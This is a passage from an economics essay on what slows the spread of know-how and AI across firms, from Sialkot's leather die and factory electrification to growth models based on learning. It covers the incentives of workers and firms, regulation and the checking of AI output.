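When the researchers asked the other firms why they weren't using the new die, the most common answer was resistance from employees. More than 90% of firms in Sialkot paid purely by the piece, and the die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so cutters would earn less while the owner saved leather. Some cutters apparently told owners that the die did not work well. One large firm that hadn't been given a die bought 40 of them, and it paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

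In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 original firms still in business. They reminded 16 of them about the benefits of the die and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 the same reminder, explained the conflict over pay to the owner, and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. The bonuses were $150 and $120, about a month's earnings.

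Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms offered bonuses had adopted it, compared with none in the other group. The numbers are small, but tests designed for small samples also found a significant effect. Explaining the pay problem to owners may have contributed to adoption, since only the firms offered bonuses heard the explanation.

The die would have saved the typical firm $413 a month, so an owner could have recovered the $270 cost of the bonuses in less than three weeks. The researchers suggest that owners either hadn't thought of changing how they paid workers or found it too much trouble. NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015) quotes their conclusion that workers probably need to expect a share of the gains. The die required little new skill, so almost none of the delay came from slow learning.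 An AI adviser could have told owners about the savings, but they would still have had to decide whether to trust it over their own cutters.

### Training a replacement

Employees now face a similar choice about AI, with more at stake. In *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, Michelle (2026) reports that workers are withholding expertise even from colleagues because they fear companies will use it to train AI. In *The question behind AI panic*, Trattner (2026) argues that workers may also hide how much faster AI has made them, since this could make them look replaceable. If so, good ways of using AI will spread slowly even between people who sit next to each other.

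It is hard to know how many people withhold knowledge, because those who do have a reason to deny it in surveys, and others may exaggerate. There is better evidence that people fear job losses. *Employees Won't Embrace AI While Leaders Keep Them Guessing* (Swanback, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of more than 42,000 people, which found that people in 34 of 37 countries expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, not more. In Szulanski's survey of transfers within companies, by contrast, the source's lack of motivation was among the least important barriers. But those employees were helping another division, and few had reason to think they would lose their jobs by doing so.

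Workers' cooperation in training AI can be valuable. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), a column by Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times, describes an experiment at Bridgewater, an investment firm. Leading AI models were right only about half the time when picking out the news and documents that mattered for the firm's investments, and improving the written instructions did not help. After Bridgewater's experts helped train a smaller model, it was right about 85% of the time.

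O'Connor concludes that people whose skills are hard to codify will have more bargaining power than they expect. She compares today's employers with Frederick Taylor, the early management consultant who sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches to record how people worked. Employers then used those records to dictate how workers did their jobs, and some workers went on strike. Observation alone would not have produced Bridgewater's model, because the experts had to contribute their judgement.

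### Paying people for what they know

If the know-how is worth more to the employer than the worker loses by sharing it, both can gain from a deal. Suppose sharing would cost a mechanic $5,000 a year for ten years and earn the mill that employs him $8,000 a year. At 5% interest, his loss is worth about $39,000 today and the mill's gain about $62,000, so both are better off if the mill pays him any amount in between.

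Neither side can easily trust the other. If the mill pays first, the mechanic may hold something back, and if he shares first, the mill no longer needs to pay. Kuang, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers*, study this problem for an employer who wants an expert to train a novice. In the best arrangement for the employer, the expert first teaches as much as possible without payment, and the employer then pays for each further instalment of teaching as soon as it can check that the novice has learned it. Both keep their word because they want the next instalment. Teaching is therefore gradual, and it is never complete if the two sides are only moderately patient.

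The result changes when the model includes retirement. The expert then teaches the novice everything he knows before he retires, because a skilled novice can no longer hurt him after that. Workers close to retirement may therefore be the most willing to teach an AI system.

An AI system might make a single payment more practical. The mill could test the trained model on repairs the mechanic had not seen, which would take less time than judging an apprentice, and a contract could tie his payment to the model's score. But the mechanic may not get much for his know-how. If ten mechanics share the same knack, the mill needs to buy it from only one of them, and the other nine gain nothing by refusing. They could get a better price by bargaining together, and O'Connor reports that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use this leverage.

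Existing labour rules cover parts of the problem. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees within a company, have a say over technology that monitors how people work. American film and television actors won a contract in 2023 that requires consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. A mechanic's diagnostic skill is harder to cover in a contract, because an AI model trained on it doesn't reproduce a recognisable face or voice. The employer also usually owns the repair logs and can learn something from them without the mechanic's consent.

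### Secrets between firms

Trade secret law helps firms keep know-how from competitors. In the United States and the European Union, a trade secret is broadly information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A mill's repair log or a model trained on it could qualify. The general skill that a mechanic takes to his next job normally does not. The law also allows a competitor to work out the same method independently.

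Much know-how has therefore spread through people changing jobs, and AI could weaken this route. If mechanics diagnose faults by consulting the frontier mill's private model, those who leave may take little know-how with them. Capturing the mechanics' know-how in the model would then help it spread to the frontier mill's other plants, but make it harder for the laggard to gain that know-how by hiring them. The model could still leak if an employee stole the file, or if paying customers trained their own model on its outputs.

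Even a firm with good reason to share may hold back its best technology. In 1997 General Motors formed a joint venture with the Chinese carmaker SAIC in exchange for access to the Chinese market. Kuang and colleagues note that the local government gave General Motors cheap land and tax incentives. SAIC learned enough to launch its own brand, Roewe, in 2006, but General Motors had still not handed over some key technologies by 2012. Slow learning may explain part of the delay, but General Motors also knew it was training a competitor.

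### AI suppliers that serve competitors

A supplier that serves many firms could spread good practice among them without the firms having to deal with their competitors. A loom manufacturer, for example, could train one model on the repair logs of all the mills it supplies and sell the model to each of them. Large AI developers have generally promised business customers not to train shared models on their data without permission, so the manufacturer would need the mills to agree.

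The best mills have the least reason to share their repair logs with a supplier that would train a model on them. Suppose the best mill would save $20,000 a year by learning about rare faults from other mills' logs, but would lose $100,000 a year in profit as its competitors caught up. It would stay out while weaker mills with no lead to lose joined, so the supplier would train its model mostly on mediocre repairs. The supplier could pay the best mill to join, or start with good mills in distant markets that do not compete with its other customers.

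Competition law may also restrict what a common supplier can pass on. The US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords used its rent-setting software to share private data and avoid competing. A model that diagnoses faults in looms is much less likely to cause this problem than one that recommends prices. The EU's Data Act, by contrast, makes some data easier to share. It gives users of connected machines a right to the data their machines produce and lets them pass it to another company. A mill could therefore take its sensor data to a new supplier, but the Act does not give it access to a competitor's data.

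A supplier banned from training on its customers' data could still learn from them by noticing which features its best customers ask for. It could then build those features into its product and sell them to everyone. Practices that become standard features could spread quickly this way, but the judgement implicit in a mill's own records would stay with the mill.

### Why control may move to headquarters

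Within a firm, the main obstacle is often that local managers gain from knowing things headquarters does not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning local tastes in food. A contract cannot specify this effort, so each manager bases it on what they expect to gain when the parties later bargain over the profits. Owning the café strengthens a manager's bargaining position, because the manager could then earn something without headquarters.

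The model divides profits by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. Let v be the value of a little more effort when one manager works with headquarters and one café. α is the fraction of v that the manager could produce alone, and λ is how many times more valuable the effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together. Leaving out a term that is the same either way, the manager's reward for the effort is

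v/6 + αv/2 if the manager owns the café, and
λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés.

The second is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is more productive whenever this condition holds. If a manager could produce a fifth as much alone, the condition would be λ > 1.6.

This comparison assumes that headquarters can own the manager's local knowledge along with the café. If it can't, owning a second café adds nothing unless that café's manager also cooperates, and the manager's reward no longer includes the gain from coordination. In that case, local ownership is always better. AI makes central ownership possible by codifying local knowledge, and central ownership is better where the gains from coordination are large.

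AI also lets headquarters process more information. If it can handle only K of N similar cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at one fifth, λ must exceed 2.49 if headquarters can handle five cafés, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries, and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence includes Mrs. Fields, a cookie chain whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and which varieties to bake. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. This is weak evidence about what AI will do, because most of the growth happened before modern AI, and mergers and cheaper transport could also have contributed.

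The model also rules out some ways for managers to resist. They cannot form a coalition without headquarters, roughly the equivalent of a union or an association of franchise owners. In the model, knowledge and the café are also worthless without each other, but a good manager could probably use some of that knowledge elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that favour local control. In some jobs, people still handle rare situations and subtle physical or social cues better than AI. A local decision-maker, human or machine, can react faster when milliseconds matter. Privacy law can prevent a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human professional to make the decision. Headquarters' knowledge may also become easier to pass on, which could make an independent café as capable as one in a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these forces to affect a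 shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though not necessarily during a turbulent transition. They also warn that people may invest less in their skills when they have less bargaining power, which would leave AI with less new know-how to capture.

### Fast inside firms, slow between them

If AI makes know-how easy to copy but firms keep it private, its spread will depend more on the size of the best firms than on the speed of copying. Suppose a practice takes one year to reach every mill in the firm that developed it, and 20 years to reach mills owned by others. If that firm owns 30% of the mills, the average wait across all mills is 14.3 years. Instant copying inside the firm would cut this only to 14 years. If the firm expanded to own 60% of the mills, the average would fall to 8.6 years, even without faster copying.

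AI may make such expansion easier. The Indian mill owners who trusted only relatives with important decisions might run more mills if they could check each mill's stock and output through an AI system. But expansion also takes money, buildings and customers, and competition authorities may object if one firm buys too many of its rivals.

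## What holds diffusion back besides know-how

A mill owner who knows exactly how the best mill works may still have good reasons to wait to copy it. The old looms still run, the building is the wrong shape for the new routines, and no competitor is taking the mill's customers. Even if AI instantly taught the owner and the mechanics everything, that knowledge alone would not shorten the delay.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

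The electrification of American factories is the standard example of such a delay. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive in 1900, according to *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*, which discusses the economic historian Paul David's work. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) put electricity's share of manufacturing power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. These three figures lie close to a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a speed δ3 of about 0.15, which implies that adoption took roughly 30 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about four years for hybrid corn in Iowa.

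David and Wright say factory electrification was delayed before the 1920s mostly because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners kept the shafts and belts and added electric motors that each drove one section of shafting, a system called group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then place the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building that didn't have to hold up the shafts. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. An owner usually needed a new factory to get all of these benefits.

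Suppose an old factory costs $1 million a year to run. A new electric one would cost $850,000 a year to run, plus $250,000 a year in interest and depreciation. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so switching would raise the annual cost from $1 million to $1.1 million. Once the old factory wears out, the owner has to pay for a new one anyway and will choose electric. If factories last 40 years and firms have built them at a steady rate, owners would wait an average of 20 years to switch, however well they understood electricity. But if the new factory cost only $700,000 a year to run, the total would be $950,000, and the owner would save money by replacing the old one immediately.

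Know-how does not seem to have been the main obstacle to electrifying factories. Henry Ford deliberately publicised the engineering details of his assembly line, which worked better with electric power than with shafts. But factories also needed cheap electricity, which became widely available only after about 1914, as large regional power companies expanded and escaped regulation by individual towns. Higher wages also encouraged electrification by giving owners more reason to save labour. After mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial workers' inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose to 50 to 70% above its level of a decade earlier.

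When these conditions came together, annual growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity rose from less than 1%, where it had been for about three decades, to more than 5% between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches. David and Wright think that changes in the labour market, as well as electric motors, contributed to this surge.

An office rarely has to replace its building to adopt AI. Its equivalent of the factory layout is the way the firm divides up work, including who approves what and which department holds which records. These arrangements are cheaper to change than a building, but they don't wear out, so a firm may never have to replace them.

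### Investment that the statistics miss

Firms that reorganise around a new technology usually spend money before they benefit. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that accountants do not record much of this spending as investment, including the cost of redesigning processes, training workers and patching software. Official productivity figures are therefore too low at first and too high later.

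Suppose a mill weaves 100 rolls of cloth a day, and its staff start spending 5% of their time setting up an AI maintenance system. Output falls to 95 rolls while recorded labour stays the same, so productivity appears to fall by 5%. The staff are producing valuable routines, but nobody counts these as output. If the routines later raise production to 108 rolls, the mill appears 8% more productive than at the start, although part of the gain is a return on the earlier investment. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, like the letter J.

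For a whole economy, the amount by which official productivity growth falls short of true growth is roughly

a × g₁ − b × g₂.

Here a is unmeasured investment as a share of output, and g₁ is the growth rate of that investment. The variable b is the income firms earn from their existing unmeasured assets, also as a share of output, and g₂ is the growth rate of those assets. Early on, a might be 5%, g₁ 40%, b 1% and g₂ 50%. Official growth would then be 1.5 percentage points too low. Years later, a might still be 5%, but g₁ might be 5%, b 10% and g₂ 15%. Official growth would then be 1.25 points too high.

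Nobody can observe this investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, they may be paying for trained staff and well-designed processes. In the version the researchers published in 2021, correcting for investment related to computer hardware and software raises the level of US productivity by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and 15.9% at the end of 2017, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between the two dates. They found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

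These corrections are uncertain because share prices can also be high when a company has little competition or investors are too optimistic. The J-curve can also be used to excuse disappointing productivity figures for years. The test is whether measured productivity eventually overshoots, which took a generation with electrification. Until then, weak growth could mean either that few firms are using AI seriously or that many are still reorganising.

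The initial dip matters to owners as well as statisticians. The mill owner sees output fall from 100 rolls a day to 95 and has to trust that the loss will lead to later gains.

### Permission, blame and checking

Some delays come from testing new products and getting them approved. AI may produce many ideas for drugs and medical devices, but as a speaker at the Hoover Institution pointed out, companies will still have to test them and take them through the regulatory process. A trial that measures whether patients are alive five years after treatment takes at least five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Other approvals are slow for worse reasons. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems caused by failing to modernise it are obvious.

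Users also need to know who will take the blame for mistakes. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025), a commentary on adoption in India, argues that technologies stall when institutions leave individuals to bear the uncertainty and the liability. An employee who relies on an AI system may get the blame for an error while the employer keeps the savings, so the employee has good reason to ignore a tool that would benefit the firm. An employer or supplier that agreed to cover the cost of errors would remove this obstacle without improving the AI.

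The alternative is to check the AI's work. A speaker in a discussion published by Brookings (2026) said that about 5% of GPT-5's answers contained mistakes, and that 3 to 7% of AI summaries added information that was not in the original. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models probably make fewer errors. Whether a firm can stop checking depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. If a check catches every error, it is worth doing when

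p × L > c,

where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss from missing one and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a missed error costs $1,000 and a check costs $20. At an error rate of 5%, each check prevents an average loss of $50, so the firm should keep checking. At 1% it prevents a loss of only $10, and the firm can stop. If a missed error costs $1 million, as it might in a hospital, the error rate has to fall below 1 in 50,000 before checking stops being worthwhile.

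Checking also limits how much time AI saves. If a report takes three hours to write and one hour to check, the job gets only four times as fast even if AI writes the report instantly. AI can help check too, since a tool that often misses errors is still useful if it catches some that people overlook.

### Owners with no reason to hurry

Competition speeds up diffusion because firms that fall behind lose customers. Where competition is weak, badly run firms can survive for a long time, as the Indian weaving mills did while a tariff protected them.

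The iron-ore mines around the Great Lakes show how quickly firms can change when they lose their protection from competition. For nearly a century, American and Canadian mines had faced no foreign competition in the region's steel market. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago at much lower prices. The economist James Schmitz found that labour productivity in the mines had changed little in the preceding decade and then doubled within a few years, mostly because of changes in work practices. Teaching the mines better practices faster would probably have achieved little before the Brazilian offer, because managers and workers had no pressing reason to change.

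If existing firms never change, a practice can spread only as new firms replace them. If new firms replace 5% of the old ones each year, half the industry has the practice after 13 or 14 years. At 10% a year, it takes between six and seven years. AI could speed this up by making it easier to start a company, but a new mill still has to find a building and win customers. And if AI favours large firms with central control, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, there may eventually be less competition to force laggards to improve.

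### Is slow diffusion just an excuse?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people and institutions will set the pace of AI's effects. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they group AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and "normal". In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan predicted that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades".

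"AI as Normal Technology", a paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, divides AI's development and spread into four stages. Developers build more capable models, companies turn the models into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not overcome the obstacles in the last two stages. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the slow parts slow.

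They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. This example also counts against their view, because use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically, which required users to learn almost nothing.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that AI has had little economic effect outside programming because the models lack the necessary abilities. He calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope" that hides this. An AI with a skilled worker's abilities would be easier to take on than a person, he says, because a company could copy one that had already proved itself, whereas a new employee may turn out to be a bad hire. Firms hire people all the time despite that risk, so Patel thinks they would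 gladly spend trillions of dollars a year on AI workers of the same quality. His main evidence that the models are not good enough is that firms spend far less than this. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because slow diffusion would also keep spending low.

Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants "integrate into the economy immediately". Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to do the same. In *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he defines AGI as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. He stresses that no such system existed at the time.

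The speed of diffusion depends heavily on whether AI is more like a new tool or a new worker. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 post, uses the history of steam engines and electric motors to predict a transition lasting decades. One reply argues that integrating an educated, enterprising newcomer takes years, months or even weeks. In another reply, Gwern Branwen describes looking for artists to design decorative capital letters for his website, a job that might have taken months and cost thousands of dollars. Once image generators were good enough, he stopped looking that same night. He faced none of the usual delays, though, because he could judge the pictures at a glance and needed nobody's permission to use them.

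One commenter doubted that typical immigrants integrate so quickly, since picking up odd jobs is very different from running an important desk at a bank. Immigrants also have legal advantages that AI systems lack, such as the ability to sign a contract or hold a professional licence. Even with those advantages, foreign doctors, including many who already had the skills, have usually had to repeat years of hospital training before practising independently in the United States. The comparison with immigrants therefore supports Byrnes in lightly regulated work and Narayanan and Kapoor in medicine.

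An immigrant also usually fills a job that already exists. Hiring one is like adding an electric motor to the old shafts, which was fairly quick but left the factory largely unchanged. Byrnes could reply that AGIs would start their own companies instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise. In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), a critic objected that shortages of chips and electricity would still slow such an expansion. Byrnes answered that people or AGIs would soon redesign products around any scarce component. This answer is more persuasive for components than for customers' trust or a regulator's approval.

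Both sides have restated their views in 2026. In February, Patel repeated the "cope" argument to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei took a middle position, saying that AI would spread much faster than earlier technologies "but not infinitely fast". He cited his company's revenue growth of about tenfold a year, but also the chores that slow customers down, such as changing security permissions and rewriting old software. He has a commercial interest in describing adoption as fast, but less reason to exaggerate the chores.

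In July, Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Even then, he argued, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November to study these bottlenecks. They call advanced AI transformative and say institutions need serious reform, but they expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do.

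The two sides disagree less about today's AI than the word "cope" suggests. In December 2025 Patel thought AI might need another five to ten years to match people at learning on the job, so he too expected it to transform the economy slowly at first. He thinks most of the delay would disappear once AI reached that point, while Narayanan and Kapoor think much of it has causes outside the AI and would remain.

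### How much a ceiling matters

The earlier formula for the total delay, T × (1 − s + s/k), shows how much the other causes of delay matter. Suppose a practice now takes 20 years to spread (T) and know-how passes k times faster.

| Know-how share (s) | Delay if transfer is 10 times faster | Delay if transfer is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.8 years | 12 years |
| 0.8 | 5.6 years | 4 years |

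If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about an industry, its know-how share is low, and even perfect teaching would make diffusion less than twice as fast. If the share were 0.8, teaching could make diffusion up to five times as fast.

There is no good measurement of s, the share of the delay that comes from slow know-how. Rough estimates from Hobler's model and the Indian mills range from about 2% to most of the delay, depending largely on what counts as slow know-how.

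Faster learning saves less time than the formula implies when stages overlap. Suppose a mill waits 12 years for its looms to wear out, and its staff spend eight years learning the new methods, starting six years in. The whole process takes 14 years. Instant learning would save only two years, because the mill would still wait 12 years to replace its looms.

AI may shorten the other stages as well. If it makes them m times faster, the delay becomes

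T × ((1 − s)/m + s/k).

With s at 0.4 and k at 10, doubling the speed of everything else cuts the delay from 12.8 years to 6.8. Going from tenfold faster transfer to instant transfer saves less than one year. A reply to *Big tech transitions are slow* explains how AI could speed up everything else. Fitting a new technology into a firm takes a certain number of hours of skilled engineering, which AI could supply itself. AI could also draft permit applications or help a manager redesign jobs. It could do less to speed up a five-year medical trial or the decisions of a city council that meets once a month.

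### Software, health care, construction and farming

Software has few of these delays. Programmers already have the equipment, automatic tests quickly catch many mistakes, and most of the work requires no licence. When AI agents became good enough at programming, many programmers changed how they worked within weeks. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saying that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and have basically worked since. *November Inflection* includes a similar account from Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. These accounts come from enthusiasts, but they are good evidence for Patel's view, because the delay ended when the models improved.

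Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months later than start-ups do. The software is just as easy to install in a large company, but it first has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. Will Larson, an engineering executive also quoted in Willison, says that adopting AI takes knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools, and ordinary IT work. One or two people in a young company may have all three, while a large company has to get three departments to cooperate.

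According to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026), reviewing AI-written code and taking responsibility for it have also become more important, and writing code less so. If a large firm is 12 months behind a start-up and spends eight of those months on approvals, teaching its programmers instantly would save at most four months. Even a 12-month delay is short compared with those in other industries.

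In health care, the main delay comes from showing that a new method is safe and settling who is responsible if it isn't. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Today's models are much better, so these figures may understate current use, but malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation still apply.

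Radiology shows that a hospital can adopt AI heavily without replacing its specialists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Railways similarly increased the demand for horses at first, because horses were needed to carry the extra goods to and from the station.

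Lack of know-how probably accounts for a small share of the delay in spreading new drugs. Suppose trials and regulatory review take eight years and doctors take another four to adopt the drug routinely. If doctors learned about it instantly, the total would fall from 12 years to eight, making diffusion 1.5 times as fast. AI could save more time by helping to recruit patients for trials or picking drugs less likely to fail.

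In construction, know-how is hard to record and the pressure to improve is weak. Every site is different, and crews often disperse when a job ends, taking what they learned with them. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson calculated that value added per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Errors in measuring prices could explain some of this, but Goolsbee and Syverson also found no improvement in the number of houses built per worker. Construction activity also didn't shift towards states where the industry was more productive, as it would if better builders were taking work from worse ones.

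Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and several other economists blame local land-use rules for part of the problem. They argue that these rules limit the size of projects, which keeps construction firms small and gives them less to gain from investing in better methods. If they are right, AI could teach a builder to mass-produce houses, but the builder still couldn't get permission to build enough of them for the method to be profitable. The know-how share could easily be higher in construction than in health care, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

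Farmers have adopted some technologies very quickly and others very slowly, depending largely on what equipment they needed. They were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after the first practical steam engine was built in 1712, because heavy steam machinery damaged the soil. In the 1920s, total factor productivity rose by 76% in American manufacturing but by only 14% on farms. Tractors were available by then, but they took decades to replace horses. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri found that the delay made economic sense, because tractors kept improving and horses remained competitive until farm wages rose, so faster learning would have done little for farmers who were right to wait.

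Hybrid corn needed no new machinery, but Alabama still trailed Iowa by 16 years in adopting it. About 12 of those years were spent mainly waiting for suitable seed. If slow learning by farmers caused all of the other four, know-how accounted for a quarter of the delay, and teaching farmers instantly would have made diffusion at most a third faster.

AI advice could spread among farmers faster than tractors did. OpenAI's engineers are working with the equipment maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised recommendations for applying pesticides. A farmer can try such advice this season with an ordinary sprayer, but may not buy a weed-pulling robot until that sprayer wears out. Testing the advice still takes time, because farmers get only one clear result a year, at harvest.

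## What faster learning would do to growth

If good practices spread in 12 years instead of 20, the economy might grow faster permanently, or it might make a one-time gain and then return to its old growth rate. Economists' models of learning can produce either result, depending on whether there is always something better left to learn.

### Learning by meeting people

Lucas (2009), in *Ideas and Growth*, starts from the premise that all knowledge is in somebody's head. Lucas and Moll (2011), in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, let people divide their time between producing goods and looking for others to learn from. In their model, a person who observes someone more productive immediately matches that person's productivity, and otherwise nothing changes. In a similar model by Perla and Tonetti, described by Ide (2026) in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission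 of Knowledge*, unproductive firms learn by copying a firm drawn at random from those still producing.

These models combine all the obstacles to learning, such as the need to practise, overcome doubts or buy spare parts, into one number. That number is the meeting rate α, which is how often a person or firm gets the chance to learn from another.

Buera and Lucas (2019) set out the simplest version. Let S be the share of weavers who produce more than some amount, such as 100 metres of cloth a day. In a short time dt, a weaver below that level has a chance α dt of meeting someone, and the chance that the other person is above the level is S. Weavers below the level make up 1 − S of the total, so

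dS/dt = αS(1 − S).

Weavers never get worse, because meeting a less productive weaver doesn't change how they work. The solution is the same logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with α as the speed and a ceiling of 100%. The share therefore takes ln(81)/α years to rise from 10% to 90%.

### From an S-curve to a growth rate

A single S-curve stops once everyone has passed the level in question. For growth to continue, there must be higher levels that only a few people have reached. The models ensure this by giving productivity a Pareto upper tail, in which the share of people above a high level z is proportional to

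z^(−1/θ).

The number θ measures how spread out the best producers are. When θ is 0.5, the exponent is −2, so raising the level tenfold cuts the number of people above it to a hundredth.

At high levels S is tiny, so 1 − S is close to 1 and the share grows exponentially at rate α:

S ≈ C × z^(−1/θ) × e^(αt),

where C is a constant. Now consider how productive someone has to be to belong to the top 1%. Setting S to 0.01 and solving for z gives

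z ≈ (100C)^θ × e^(αθt).

The entry level for the top 1% therefore grows at rate αθ. The same is true of any other small share, and in the long run the rest of the distribution keeps pace, so average productivity grows at

g = αθ.

Economists often set θ at 0.5, which Lucas chose to match the spread of American earnings. For growth of 2% a year, α then has to be 0.04. Doubling α to 0.08 would double growth to 4%, and output would double about every 17 years instead of every 35. If AI could even modestly improve how people learn from one another, the gain would eventually be worth more than almost any single invention.

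There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. An α of 0.04 means that a person gets one chance to learn from someone else every 25 years on average. At that rate, a practice would take about 110 years to spread from 10% to 90% of people, whereas electric motors took roughly 30 years in American factories and hybrid corn took four in Iowa. This α is the value that produces 2% growth if all growth comes from copying others, not a measurement of how fast practices spread.

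The effect would be smaller if some growth comes from other sources. In a September 2025 version of his paper, Ide assumed that 65% of growth comes from the diffusion of tacit knowledge. If so, doubling α would raise growth from 2% to about 3.3%. Ide based this rough 65% figure on two studies, which estimated that technology from abroad accounts for about 40% and 25% of productivity growth in rich countries. He took the midpoint and doubled it, assuming that domestic diffusion matters just as much.

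AI could also change whom people learn from. In the basic model people meet at random, so a weaver has only one chance in a hundred of meeting someone with a practice that 1% of weavers use. If every meeting were with someone who had the practice, the equation would become

dS/dt = α(1 − S).

With α still at 0.04, the practice would spread from 1% to 90% of weavers in 57 years instead of 170. A system that directed each mill to the right example could therefore spread the practice much faster without giving anyone more opportunities to learn.

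If AI made learning quicker, people might also spend more time on it because the return would be higher, or use some of the saved time to produce more goods. In Lucas and Moll's model, people have too little reason to learn. Someone who picks up a better practice becomes an example for others, but the model has no prices, so nobody pays for the example.

### When there is nothing better to copy

The formula g = αθ requires an endless supply of better practices already in use. In the published version of *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, Lucas and Moll explicitly assume that the stock of good ideas waiting to be discovered never runs out. But in a real industry, the owner of the best mill has nobody better to copy.

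Ide defends the endless tail as shorthand for an economy in which people with limited skills keep drawing ideas from an unlimited pool. In the earlier version of his paper, he also cited De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr's comparison with Leonardo da Vinci's inventions, which existed as ideas before anyone could make them work. Both defences require new practices to keep becoming usable, which faster copying alone does not guarantee.

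Suppose instead that the frontier stands still and average productivity is 70% of the frontier level. Closing half the gap would bring the average to 85%, which is 21% more output. That is about 2% of extra growth a year if it takes ten years, or 0.5% a year if it takes forty. After that, the extra growth shrinks as the gap closes. Closing the whole gap would raise output by only 43%. The 70% figure is illustrative. Some of the measured productivity gap between firms also comes from differences in products and prices, which copying a practice would not remove.

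For the first decade, this one-off gain would look the same in growth figures as a lasting change. An economy that closed half the gap in ten years would grow about 2 percentage points faster during that time, the same increase that doubling α produces in the learning model.

The frontier does move, of course. If it improves by g a year and the average firm is D years behind, the average firm's productivity is e^(−gD) of the best. Cutting the delay by d years raises output by a factor of

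e^(gd).

Suppose AI cuts the delay from 20 years to 12.8, which happens when the know-how share is 0.4 and know-how spreads ten times faster. Output ends up 7.5% higher than it would have been if the frontier improves by 1% a year, and 15.5% higher if it improves by 2%. After the catch-up, the average firm again grows at the same rate as the frontier.

Faster diffusion might also change how fast the frontier advances. If more mills used the best practice, more mechanics could improve it. But a mill that expected its competitors to copy every improvement within months would have less reason to pay for experiments. The basic learning models leave out spending on invention, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

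### Experts' time as the scarce input

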